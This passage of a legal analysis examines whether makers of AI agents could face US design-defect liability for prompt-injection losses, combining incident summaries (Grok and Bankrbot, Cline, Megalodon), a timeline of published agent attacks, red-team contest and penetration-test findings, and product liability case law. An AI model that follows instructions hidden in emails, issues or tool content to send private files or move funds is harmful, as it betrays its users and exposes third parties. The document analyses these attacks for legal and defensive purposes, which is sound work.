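AMBCrypto reports that the attacker returned 80% to 88% of the funds, though official statements had not fully verified this. If the report is right, the final loss was between $18,000 and $40,000. It is hard to say who should have prevented the loss, because Grok produced the authorisation, Bankrbot acted on it without an adequate check, and the wallet's permissions made the transfer possible.

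Other stories have much weaker support. In one widely repeated story, a procurement agent approved $5 million in false orders, but there is no named victim or official confirmation, so it is not good evidence.

Some attacks on agents involve no persuasion. Check Point Research describes malware called Megalodon that hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon and planted itself in Claude Code and other coding tools, where it survived a restart. These tools automatically load certain files from a project, which is convenient for developers but also lets malware persist. The attack abuses a feature, but counting it as a prompt injection would inflate the figures.

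### Why there are so few confirmed losses

Few losses have been confirmed, perhaps partly because they are hard to discover. If the mail assistant sends a contract to a stranger, the mail server's log shows an ordinary message from the user's account. Without the text that the model read just before it called the mail tool, an investigator could blame the leak on a careless employee or a stolen password.

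Some makers have relied on monitoring designed for other software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's tests of two commercial agent products in 2025. One development team assumed that its existing cloud systems, with their logging and alarms, were secure enough because they had already hosted other applications. But those applications had fixed functions, while an agent can write and run new code in response to whatever it reads.

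A company that discovers an attack may have no duty to make it public. Laws on data breaches generally concern personal data, so they may not apply if an agent deletes files or pays a false invoice. Publicity is also embarrassing. The Cline and Grok cases became known partly because they happened in public, on npm and X.

The companies that run mail systems, assistants and security filters see most attempted attacks. Outsiders mostly study the open web because, as Google notes, it is easy to observe. The open web is probably a poor place to look for theft from private accounts. Security companies also have a commercial reason to stress the danger, and agent vendors have one to play it down. Independent researchers would need access to both kinds of data to estimate how often attacks succeed.

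### What makers could have known, and when

The warnings began well before the confirmed losses. This record includes official advice and some of the main public demonstrations. The dates for Invariant Labs, Trail of Bits and Aikido Security come from SmarterArticles.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | MITRE | Prompt injection joins the public catalogue of weaknesses |
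| April 2025 | Invariant Labs | A rogue MCP server can make an agent send out a user's WhatsApp history |
| June 2025 | Willison | Private data, outside text and a way to send data out are dangerous together |
| October 2025 | Trail of Bits | Commands approved in advance as safe can run an attacker's code |
| December 2025 | Aikido Security | Agents that read outsiders' text on GitHub can leak a project's secret keys |
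| February 2026 | Microsoft | Ordinary businesses are trying to plant instructions in assistants' memories |
| May 2026 | Six government agencies | Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| August 2026 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Safeguards built into a model or agent framework are not enough by themselves |

The December 2025 warning most weakens any claim that the attack was a surprise. Aikido had shown the same general pattern that led to Cline's loss about two months later, and demonstrated it on Google's own Gemini CLI project. Google fixed the problem within four days. Khan also publicly described Cline's particular weakness eight days before the unauthorised release. After that, a maker of a similar agent could not reasonably have called the attack unforeseeable.

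The leading AI developers had more direct evidence from the public contest they worked on with government institutes, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reported the results in March. Participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so the success rates don't transfer directly to products. But the results made it hard to believe that good model training had eliminated the problem.

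A maker's staff sometimes misjudge a risk that the maker could have known about. One product in IBM's tests helped developers fix problems reported on GitHub, and started work when a developer tagged a report. Eykholt and colleagues showed that an outsider could hide instructions in the report where the developer would not see them. When they later asked the product's team what protections it had relied on, the team said that a developer who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The team had considered consent, but had not recognised that a developer could not consent to actions prompted by hidden instructions.

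By December 2026, the maker of the mail assistant could expect strangers to try this kind of attack, because Barracuda had already found phishing messages written to manipulate AI assistants. None of the confirmed losses above involved a document stolen through an email, and there was no public figure for how often such a theft would succeed. The maker could have measured the rate for its own product by testing it with methods that researchers had already published.

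## What courts have held about foreseeable misuse

To hold a maker liable in most US design cases, a claimant must show that the design was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not just that the maker could have foreseen an attack. State law governs most of these questions, so the answers vary by state. Nearly all the leading cases concern cars, machines and other physical goods.

### Two tests for a bad design

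A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from the maker's plans, as when one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes. It has a design defect when the plans are dangerous, and every unit matches them. Saying that a product worked as designed therefore answers a claim of a manufacturing defect, but not a claim of a design defect.

The best-known modern definition of a defective design is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Restatements are summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body, and they bind a court only if it adopts them. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design*, a legal article, quotes the section's central requirement that the claimant prove the maker could have reduced or avoided the product's "foreseeable risks of harm" by adopting "a reasonable alternative design". Leaving out that alternative must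 also make the product not reasonably safe.

Comment m of the Restatement limits liability to uses that a seller could reasonably be expected to foresee, so sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse. Under comment p, misuse can affect whether the product was defective, what caused the harm and how the parties share responsibility, but it does not automatically defeat a claim.

Scholars disagree about how many states follow section 2(b). Sharkey (2024) writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that few courts have adopted the section's demanding rule on alternative designs, although most weigh, in some form, a design's risks against its usefulness.

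California uses two tests from its Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a loader that could lift 5,000 pounds to 32 feet. He was raising lumber on steeply sloping ground when his co-workers saw the load begin to tip and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and falling lumber hit him. His experts testified that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The defence experts replied that he had misused the loader by operating it on ground that called for a crane.

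The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use", and they found for the defendants by ten votes to two. The state's highest court reversed, partly because the jurors should have considered reasonably foreseeable uses as well. It held that a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
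- **Risk and benefit:** the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 machines and could fit each with a $200 guard. Together, the guards would prevent four injuries costing $100,000 each. They would cost $200,000 and prevent $400,000 of harm, so leaving them out looks unreasonable. Real juries rarely have such exact figures, and the answer could change if the guards also stopped many customers from doing the work they bought the machine for.

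Under *Barker*, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the technical evidence. Section 2(b) is harder on claimants because they must prove that there was a better alternative design.

The Supreme Court of California later narrowed the consumer test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule claimed that a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor upwards into her ankles. The court held that ordinary drivers don't know how safely a car's frame and brackets should behave in such a crash, so the jurors should have been told only to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. It still upheld her $1.65 million award because the mistaken instruction had probably not affected the verdict. The consumer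 test still applies to failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the test.

Someone suing over the mail assistant could plausibly argue that ordinary users expect strangers not to get their files just by asking. But a court following *Soule* might reply that few people know how safely an agent should handle requests in an inbox. The case would then depend on the design's risks and benefits, and the tests of redesigned agents would become important evidence.

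### From intended use to foreseeable use

Early product liability law mainly protected people who used a product as its maker intended. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, California's highest court first limited liability to products that were unsafe for their intended use, and the previous Restatement excluded injuries from mishandling and excessive use. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to cars, holding that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if its maker can foresee them.

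The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected that view in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. The car's solid steering shaft ran from just ahead of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that the shaft made his injuries worse, not that it caused the crash. General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer in a collision, and the trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

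The appeals court reversed. It reasoned that nobody intends a crash, but people cannot drive on public roads without many cars crashing. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A maker that knows this has to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. But the court did not require makers to build an accident-proof car, "or even one that floats on water", and it held them liable only for the extra injury their design caused.

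The driver in *Larsen* was using the car normally, but the worker in *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1976) knowingly did something dangerous. Paul Micallef operated a printing press. When a speck of material spoiled the pages, operators removed it by holding a piece of plastic against the spinning plate. They kept the press running because restarting it took at least three hours. While Micallef was removing a speck this way, the press pulled in the plastic and his hand.

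Micallef knew the danger, and his foreman had just told him to be careful. But the manufacturer's staff had watched the operators work this way. An engineer testified that at least three types of guard would have protected Micallef without getting in his way, and that two of them had been available for over 30 years.

New York's highest court ordered a new trial. It held that a maker must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks both when people use a product as intended and when they put it to "an unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use". The case is especially relevant to agents because the maker had seen the practice. A vendor whose own records show users approving actions without reading them would be in much the same position as the maker of the press.

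Misuse can still defeat a claim. In *Muncy v. General Motors* (1962), a Texas case that the Eighth Circuit discussed in *Larsen*, the claimant objected to an ignition that let drivers remove the key with the engine running. State law required drivers to stop the engine before leaving a car unattended. The Texas court would not presume that General Motors should have expected drivers to break that law, and the claim failed. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Micallef*, where the court asked what operators actually did.

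Mallory Harcourt lost a more recent case in the California Court of Appeal, *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), for a different reason. She had left her key fob in her new Tesla with the door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, moved the gear selector and drove the car into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. The car had a feature that required a PIN to drive it, but the owner had to set it up. Harcourt had not read the manual and did not know the feature existed.

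The court accepted that makers can foresee children setting cars in motion. Harcourt lost because she had relied only on the consumer expectations test, and the court thought the accident too unusual for ordinary drivers to have settled expectations about it. The trial judge had said Harcourt "may be right" that the car was defective. An agent's failures are likely to be at least as unfamiliar to a jury, so a claimant would be unwise to abandon the risk-benefit argument.

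### When the misuse is somebody else's crime

The stranger who writes to the mail assistant acts on purpose and may be committing a crime. Courts are more reluctant to hold a company liable for deliberate misuse by an outsider than for a user's mistake. The maker can argue that it had no duty to control a criminal, and that the crime broke the causal chain, so the law should treat the criminal's choice, not the product's design, as the cause of the harm.

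Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception when the chance that a third person will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. The third person's act does not excuse the defendant in that case, even if it is a crime. Suppose a company carelessly sells a door lock that any key can open. A burglary does not excuse the company, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. But the company is not liable if someone throws the lock through a neighbour's window, because a better lock would have been just as easy to throw.

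In *Micallef*, the New York Court of Appeals quoted similar reasoning from a New Jersey case about a machine that lacked a safety device. The New Jersey court thought it would be anomalous to require the device and then excuse the maker for the injury the device was meant to prevent.

#### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

The litigation over stolen Hyundai and Kia cars involves the closest parallel to an attack on an agent. An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its electronically coded key. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc.* (2025) describes 25 models, sold between 2011 and 2022, that had neither an immobiliser nor an equivalent. In late 2020, teenagers began posting videos that showed how to break a window, remove a cover under the steering column and turn the ignition with a USB connector, often in under a minute. Thefts rose sharply, and the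 thieves caused accidents and committed other crimes.

There was unusually strong evidence that a safer alternative existed. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) cites a report that 26% of the Hyundai and Kia vehicles sold in the United States in 2015 had immobilisers, compared with 96% of other makers' vehicles. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, the companies fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada and Europe.

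Seventeen cities and towns sued Hyundai and Kia over what the car thefts had cost them. In their motion to dismiss, the companies blamed social media, the thieves and the cities' own policing. The district judge let most of the claims proceed, and the companies appealed.

In a companion ruling with the same title, the Ninth Circuit (2025) allowed the negligence claims under Wisconsin and Ohio law to continue. In Wisconsin, everyone owes ordinary care to people they could foreseeably harm. For the Ohio claims, the judges distinguished a duty to design a car carefully from a duty to control car thieves. The same distinction would help someone suing over the mail assistant, because the vendor decides what the assistant may do before any stranger writes to it.

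This is only limited support. The judges had to assume that the cities' allegations were true, and the ruling is not binding precedent. One of the three judges dissented, reasoning that a federal safety standard was meant to let car makers choose their own anti-theft technology, so state law could not require immobilisers. *Hyundai and Kia Theft Lawsuits Aren't Over* also reports a separate district court ruling that Ohio law bars the Ohio cities' negligence claims.

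The Ninth Circuit found no precedent that resolved whether the companies owed the cities a duty under New York law. It referred the question to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, which agreed to answer it in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, urged the court not to impose a duty to protect against crime solely because the crime was foreseeable. The Chamber lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026, apparently before the court had answered.

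A separate settlement with state attorneys general required a redesign. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave* (2025), the companies must put immobilisers or equivalent technology in future vehicles and offer a hardware upgrade for older ones. The upgrade is a zinc sleeve that protects the ignition, according to OPB's *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles under a deal* (2025). Thieves had taken one man's car seven times after an earlier software fix. The settlement does not establish that the design was defective, but it changed the product before any court had decided the question.

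#### Guns that "work too well"

Gun makers have had more success with the argument that their products worked as designed. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that the makers should have taken more care over marketing and distribution. New York's highest court noted that nobody called the guns defective and that "if anything, the problem is that they work too well". It found that the makers owed no such duty, because they were several sales removed from the killers, the number of possible claimants was very large, and the relatives had not shown that different marketing would have prevented the deaths.

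The Ninth Circuit contrasted this with the cities' claim that the cars lacked an adequate safety feature. A gun must be able to fire to be useful, but a car does not need to start for anyone with a USB connector. The mail assistant seems closer to the car, because it has to be able to send documents but users do not need it to send private ones to any stranger who asks. The comparison is weaker when the user's instruction is so broad that even a carefully designed assistant cannot identify which requests the user wants answered.

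State courts disagreed about whether even gun makers could be liable for criminal misuse of their products. In 2002, Ohio's highest court let Cincinnati sue gun makers for negligence, including negligent design. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits over the criminal misuse of guns. Gun makers' later victories under that statute are therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat another product.

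### The maker's other replies

A maker could once defeat a claim by showing that the danger was obvious. Under *Campo v. Scofield*, a 1950 New York case, the maker of a machine only had to keep it free of hidden dangers. The New York Court of Appeals abandoned that rule in *Micallef*. It agreed with a court in Washington state that the law "ought to discourage misdesign rather than encouraging it in its obvious form". An obvious danger still matters when jurors decide whether the injured person was careless. If a vendor showed that everyone knows about prompt injection, a court following *Micallef* could treat that knowledge as evidence about the user's care without dismissing the claim.

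A maker can have a stronger defence when someone alters the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a substantial alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the maker could have foreseen it. A deployer that rewrites an agent's code to remove a check resembles that employer. The defence looks weaker if the deployer switches off a confirmation step in the settings, because the vendor built the product to run without it.

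A maker can also argue that no safer design was practical when it sold the product. In *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit required only as much safety as was reasonably possible under "the present state of the art". Industry practice is relevant but does not settle the question. The defence in *Barker* pointed out that no competing loader of similar height had stabilising arms, but the Supreme Court of California still ordered a new trial. The court added that under strict liability, which concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct, a jury may find a design unsafe in hindsight even if the maker took reasonable precautions.

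A manufacturer that never looked for a safer design has a weak defence. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machinery company Ingersoll-Rand, whose competitors already offered several safety features. One of its managers called testing additional features a "complete waste of time". The court held that the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and that the company had not done enough to reduce the risks. An agent vendor that has never tested its product with an outside check on tool calls could face the same criticism. The vendor would have a stronger defence for an agent sold in 2023, before researchers had published designs such as CaMeL, than for one sold in late 2026.

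*In Compliance Magazine* describes the law as unclear on whether an unforeseeable misuse becomes foreseeable once people are found to have tried it after the sale. The answer could decide a case about a machine sold ten years ago. It may matter less for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, since the vendor can keep changing the product after it learns of an attack.

### Why a warning may not be enough

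Under a comment to section 402A of the older Restatement, a seller that gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and a product that was safe for anyone who did so was not defective.

The third Restatement takes a stricter view, and many courts agree with it. Under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. The comment reasons that a warning may not reach users, and that those who see it may be inattentive or have little motivation to obey. Harcourt never opened the manual. Micallef had heard a warning moments before his injury, but following it strictly would have meant stopping the press for hours.

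Warnings do least to protect people other than the user. A note in a Kia manual would not have helped a pedestrian struck by a stolen car. If the mail assistant sends out the supplier's contract, the supplier may lose as much as the user, even though the supplier never agreed to the product's terms.

A manufacturer may have to warn users of a danger as well as design a safer product. In *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit acknowledged that General Motors would not sell many Corvairs if its sales pitch mentioned the extra danger in a head-on collision, but it still thought reasonable care required the company to disclose such a hidden danger.

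Agent vendors could use an exception to the rule, under which an adequate warning is usually enough if no reasonable alternative design exists. A vendor might cite the impossibility proofs to argue that no such design exists, but a claimant does not have to propose a perfect model. The claimant would only need to show that a check on recipients, or approval before private files leave the account, would have made the product reasonably safe at an acceptable cost.

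Approval prompts fall somewhere between a warning label and a machine guard. A prompt that holds back one unusual email until the user answers works much like a guard, because it prevents the harm in the meantime. A prompt that appears on nearly every task protects users little better than a warning label.

### How far the comparison with software goes

These cases are better authority on the general duty than on how a jury would judge a particular design. The appeals courts in *Larsen*, *Micallef* and *Barker* sent the disputes back to the trial courts, and the cities' claims against Hyundai and Kia had not reached a trial when the Ninth Circuit ruled. It is well established that a maker must consider foreseeable misuse, but less settled that this duty extends to a third person's crime, particularly in states where foreseeability alone does not create a duty.

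The harm is also different, since most of the injured people had broken bones or crushed hands, while the mail assistant's user has lost control of a document. The courts in these cases did not decide whether an agent is a product or whether a leak is a kind of harm that product liability law covers.

Testing an alternative design can be much cheaper with software, which helps a claimant. Soule's experts relied on crash tests and a similar accident involving another Camaro. Someone suing over the mail assistant could run the stranger's message through a copy of the product hundreds of times, with and without a proposed check, if the vendor had kept the right version and records of the model's input.

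Such tests would matter because the claimant has to prove that the safer design would have made a difference. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California agreed with General Motors that a defect is not a legal cause of injuries that would have happened without it. A claimant can prove this difference more easily for a check on recipients than for a better-trained model, because the model's behaviour can still vary between attempts.

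## Whether design-defect law reaches agents

Someone who sues over the mail assistant faces two hurdles before a jury can weigh its design. Strict product liability requires a product, and nearly every tort claim requires a kind of loss that tort law compensates. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no design-defect suits over prompt injection and no known rulings. The best guide is how judges have ruled in cases about chatbots, ride-hailing apps, stolen card numbers and hackable cars.

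### Is an agent a product?

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and for decades judges mostly kept software out of it. *From Code to Courtroom*, by Berbari and Laws, collects examples. A federal court in Kentucky held in 2000 that the ideas in video games are not products, and later courts treated Amazon's website and Airbnb's app as services. Some legislatures wrote the limit into statute. Tennessee's definition of a product requires a tangible object or goods, and Ohio's requires tangible personal property. A claimant in those states might do better to sue for negligence, which does not require a product.

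The best-known departure is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service.

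Some of the mother's allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the design, alleging that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that the company had programmed its characters with human mannerisms. The judge accepted that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The design claims could therefore proceed as product liability claims, but the claims about content could not.

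The line between design and words is hard to draw for a chatbot. The judge counted the mannerisms, including stuttering and sounds like "Uhm", as design even though they reach the user as words. The line is easier to draw for an agent. When the mail assistant sends the contract, the damage comes from sending it and would be the same if the cover note were blank.

The closest case is probably *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), which Berbari and Laws also describe. Lyft's app had approved a driver whose photograph did not match the licence in the application, and the driver and an accomplice sexually assaulted a passenger. A federal judge in Kansas declined to treat software as always a product or never one, and let the claim proceed because the alleged harm resulted from how the app verified drivers. The mail assistant's fault is similar because it acted for someone without checking whether he was entitled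 to what he asked for.

*Garcia* is not strong precedent, however. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Arnold & Porter, in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), points out that the case settled before anyone decided the merits. The firm advises AI companies, but it is right that a settlement establishes no general theory of duty or defect. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may give claimants "false hope".

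### What 2026 added

Product liability claims over AI are increasing much faster than courts are resolving them. In February, California's Superior Court coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI, twelve by the National Law Review's count, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, therefore read too much into the order and its title when they take them as further evidence that courts are willing to embrace product liability arguments against AI.

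A federal ruling in April was also procedural. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the family's similar suit in state court was not enough reason to drop the federal case.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed on 1 June, and its ten counts include strict liability (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of the October allegations echo claims the states had recently settled with Meta.

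OpenAI and Google still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability claims, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google's argument would not fit a claim about a missing check on recipients well, because such a check is ordinary software and would work the same way whatever the model wrote.

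A March verdict against the companies behind Instagram and YouTube may matter more than any of these filings. The jury found them negligent in how they designed and operated their platforms. In 2023, a California judge overseeing coordinated cases against social media companies had ruled that the platforms were not products, but had allowed negligence claims to continue. McWaters and Stubblefield mention both decisions. Together, the decisions suggest that a vendor can convince a court that its system is not a product and still have to defend the design before a jury.

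So a claim over the mail assistant seems able to clear the first hurdle. Courts that follow *Garcia* or *Doe* would probably treat the missing check as a feature of a product, and a claimant in other courts could sue for negligence instead.

### The economic-loss rule

The economic-loss rule is the second and bigger obstacle. Under this rule, a person who has lost only money usually cannot recover it by suing for negligence or product liability. For example, if a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can sue its maker in tort, but if the toaster just stops working, the owner has to rely on the contract of sale or a warranty.

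Courts give two main reasons for the rule. Buyers and sellers can decide in their contract who bears a commercial risk and set the price accordingly. Financial losses also spread much further than physical ones. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, local businesses sued over lost customers. California's highest court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit which of these losses to compensate.

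Data theft has often fallen under the rule. Hackers stole payment card data from the retailer TJX in the mid-2000s, and banks sued TJX for the cost of fraud and replacement cards. In 2009 a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law rejected their negligence claim. The banks argued that the card data was property and that the breach made it worthless. The court accepted that data can have value but rejected the argument because nothing had been physically destroyed.

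Pennsylvania's highest court reached the opposite result in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had taken the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care of it. Because this duty did not come from a contract, the employees could sue for purely financial losses.

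The firm that used the mail assistant has a claim more like the banks'. It still has its contract with the supplier, but it has lost secrecy and perhaps its bargaining position. It bought the assistant under terms that probably limit what the vendor owes. The supplier's claim is somewhat stronger because it never agreed to those terms, but in many states its loss would still count as purely economic. *Dittman* would help most if the leaked file contained employees' personal details and the employees sued the firm that held them, but the vendor would not be part of that case.

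Other agents can do harm that the rule doesn't cover. For example, if a stranger induces an agent to turn on a stove, someone could get burned. An agent that deletes files is a borderline case, because the owner can argue that destroyed data is damaged property.

### When nobody has been hurt yet

In the best-known car-hacking case, drivers sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors in 2015 because researchers had shown that outsiders could take over some cars' controls. A federal judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2017. Nobody had hacked the drivers' cars, and the courts found the risk of a future hack too speculative to count as the injury that federal courts require.

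Jeep owners had stronger facts. In 2015, two researchers remotely took control of a moving Jeep with a reporter at the wheel, and the manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The owners argued that they had overpaid for insecure cars, but in 2022 another federal appeals court ruled against them because they had not supported that claim with evidence when the manufacturer challenged it.

A similar problem arose in a suit accusing Google of tracking users' private communications through Gemini, an AI assistant that reads mail. A judge dismissed the suit because the users had given too few specifics about what data Google accessed or what harm might follow, but allowed them to try again, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

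A firm whose contract has gone to a stranger can show more than a fear of future harm, so these cases would not necessarily bar its claim. They do bar most people who want to act earlier. A researcher who demonstrates the leak in a test account, or a customer who worries after reading about it, can't use private tort law to force a redesign. State attorneys general have more options because they can sue under consumer-protection statutes, as Florida has done alongside its tort claims.

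### Whether the stranger's message is misuse

The press operator in *Micallef* needed the rule on foreseeable misuse because he was doing something the manufacturer had not intended. The mail assistant's user doesn't need that rule, since he was using the product as advertised.

The stranger seems more like an outside attacker than a careless user, though the vendor will reply that he misused the product. He only sent an email. He had no account with the vendor and may not have known which assistant would read his message.

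The label affects the vendor's defences. If the user misused the assistant, a jury could reduce his award or find that he caused his own loss. If the stranger is an attacker, the vendor has to rely on the usual arguments about duty and causation in third-party crime cases. OpenAI made this kind of argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

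That argument would be weaker coming from the mail assistant's vendor. The gunman was ChatGPT's own user and the victims were outsiders, whereas the mail assistant acted for an outsider against the vendor's own customer, in a way that researchers had described publicly for years.

A Ninth Circuit ruling from early August 2026 gives the vendor some help. The court decided that, under the federal hacking law, it is a person, not an agent, who "accesses" a computer. Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, thinks the hard part is working out which person. If it is the stranger, the vendor can more easily describe the leak as the stranger's crime. But that law was not written to settle whether a product's design was defective.

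### The mail assistant before a jury

Suppose a claimant clears both hurdles. The jury then has to weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits.

The alternative design would probably be the check on recipients, which holds a private file for the user's approval if the recipient can't already open it.

Here is a rough calculation for 10,000 users over one year. All the figures are invented except the success rate, which is the lowest in the Gray Swan contest.

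1. Each user receives one serious attack. At a success rate of 0.5%, 50 attacks succeed.
2. Each leak costs $20,000, so the total loss is $1 million.
3. The check interrupts each user twice per working day for ten seconds. Over 250 days that comes to about 1.4 hours. At $40 an hour, the interruptions cost about $56 per user, or $556,000 in all.
4. If users catch 80% of the attacks when the prompt appears, the check prevents $800,000 of losses and is worth having. If they catch only 40%, it prevents $400,000 and isn't.

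Users must catch about 56% of the attacks for the check to break even. At the contest's highest success rate, 8.5%, the losses would be $17 million, and the check would pay for itself even if most people ignored the prompt. Neither rate comes from real mail, so the two sides would dispute which was more accurate.

The claimant's best argument is that the case has little to do with language models. The vendor let its product send private files to addresses found in strangers' emails. The vendor could have kept every other function and left out only that one. Few users would want a stranger to be able to trigger it, and the vendor knew that strangers would try.

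The vendor's best argument to the jury is that an assistant with the check would be annoying to use and would leak almost as often. People buy the assistant so that they don't have to look at every reply. Firms often keep poor records of who may open which files, so the check would also stop legitimate replies, such as one to the supplier's new lawyer or to a customer who wants a price list from a private folder. Users who see such prompts all day stop reading them.

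Both arguments depend on how often users send private files to people who have no access to them, which the vendor can probably find in its own logs. If this happens once a week, the claimant's design has almost no drawbacks, but if it happens thirty times a day, the vendor has a real defence. Under California's *Barker* test, the vendor would have to produce that evidence. Where courts follow section 2(b) of the third Restatement, the claimant would have to obtain the logs from the vendor before trial.

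The user's own choices also matter. *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) concerned a school bus sold without a reversing alarm, an optional extra that the bus company had decided against. New York's highest court said a seller may leave such a choice to the buyer only if the buyer knows the product well and knows the safety feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can judge the risk for its own use.

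A large company whose security staff switched off the recipient check after reading about the danger would fit that description, but a small firm that never found the setting would not. The supplier didn't choose anything either, but the New York court's rule can protect a seller even when the injured person had no say, as in *Scarangella*, where the driver hit by the bus had not declined the alarm herself.

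The claimant seems to have the stronger argument about design, at least if the check was off by default, but could still lose because the only damage was a leaked file.

### What legal scholars propose

Scholars disagree about which branch of tort law suits these cases. Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky have argued for a defect model in cybersecurity, while Ketan Ramakrishnan and his co-authors prefer negligence. A defect case would focus on the product. A negligence case would focus on the maker's conduct, such as what it tested and how it responded to warnings.

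For the mail assistant, a jury would hear much the same evidence under either approach: the recipient check, its cost and the published attacks. The approaches would differ for a vendor that had tested its product thoroughly and still shipped a bad default. Careful testing might persuade a jury that the vendor behaved reasonably, but it would not make the default any safer. Negligence avoids the dispute over what counts as a product, but neither approach removes the economic-loss rule.

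Much of the recent work concerns foreseeability. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers negligence claims for personal injury, such as one over a hospital's scheduling agent that postpones a heart patient's urgent operation. He expects developers to argue that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events, and the injured person to describe the risk in general terms. The outcome can depend on which description the judge adopts.

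How predictable the mail assistant's failure was depends on how broadly it is described. Hardly anybody could have predicted that one sentence in one email would lead one version of a model to pick out one contract, but many people had predicted in print that a stranger's text would lead an agent to send out private files.

Abungu argues for the broad description, especially when a judge decides whether the developer owed any duty of care. In states that rely heavily on foreseeability at that stage, he wants courts to accept as a general rule that agents may foreseeably cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would consider the detailed facts later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was a close enough cause of the injury. They would still rule out liability for freak accidents at those stages.

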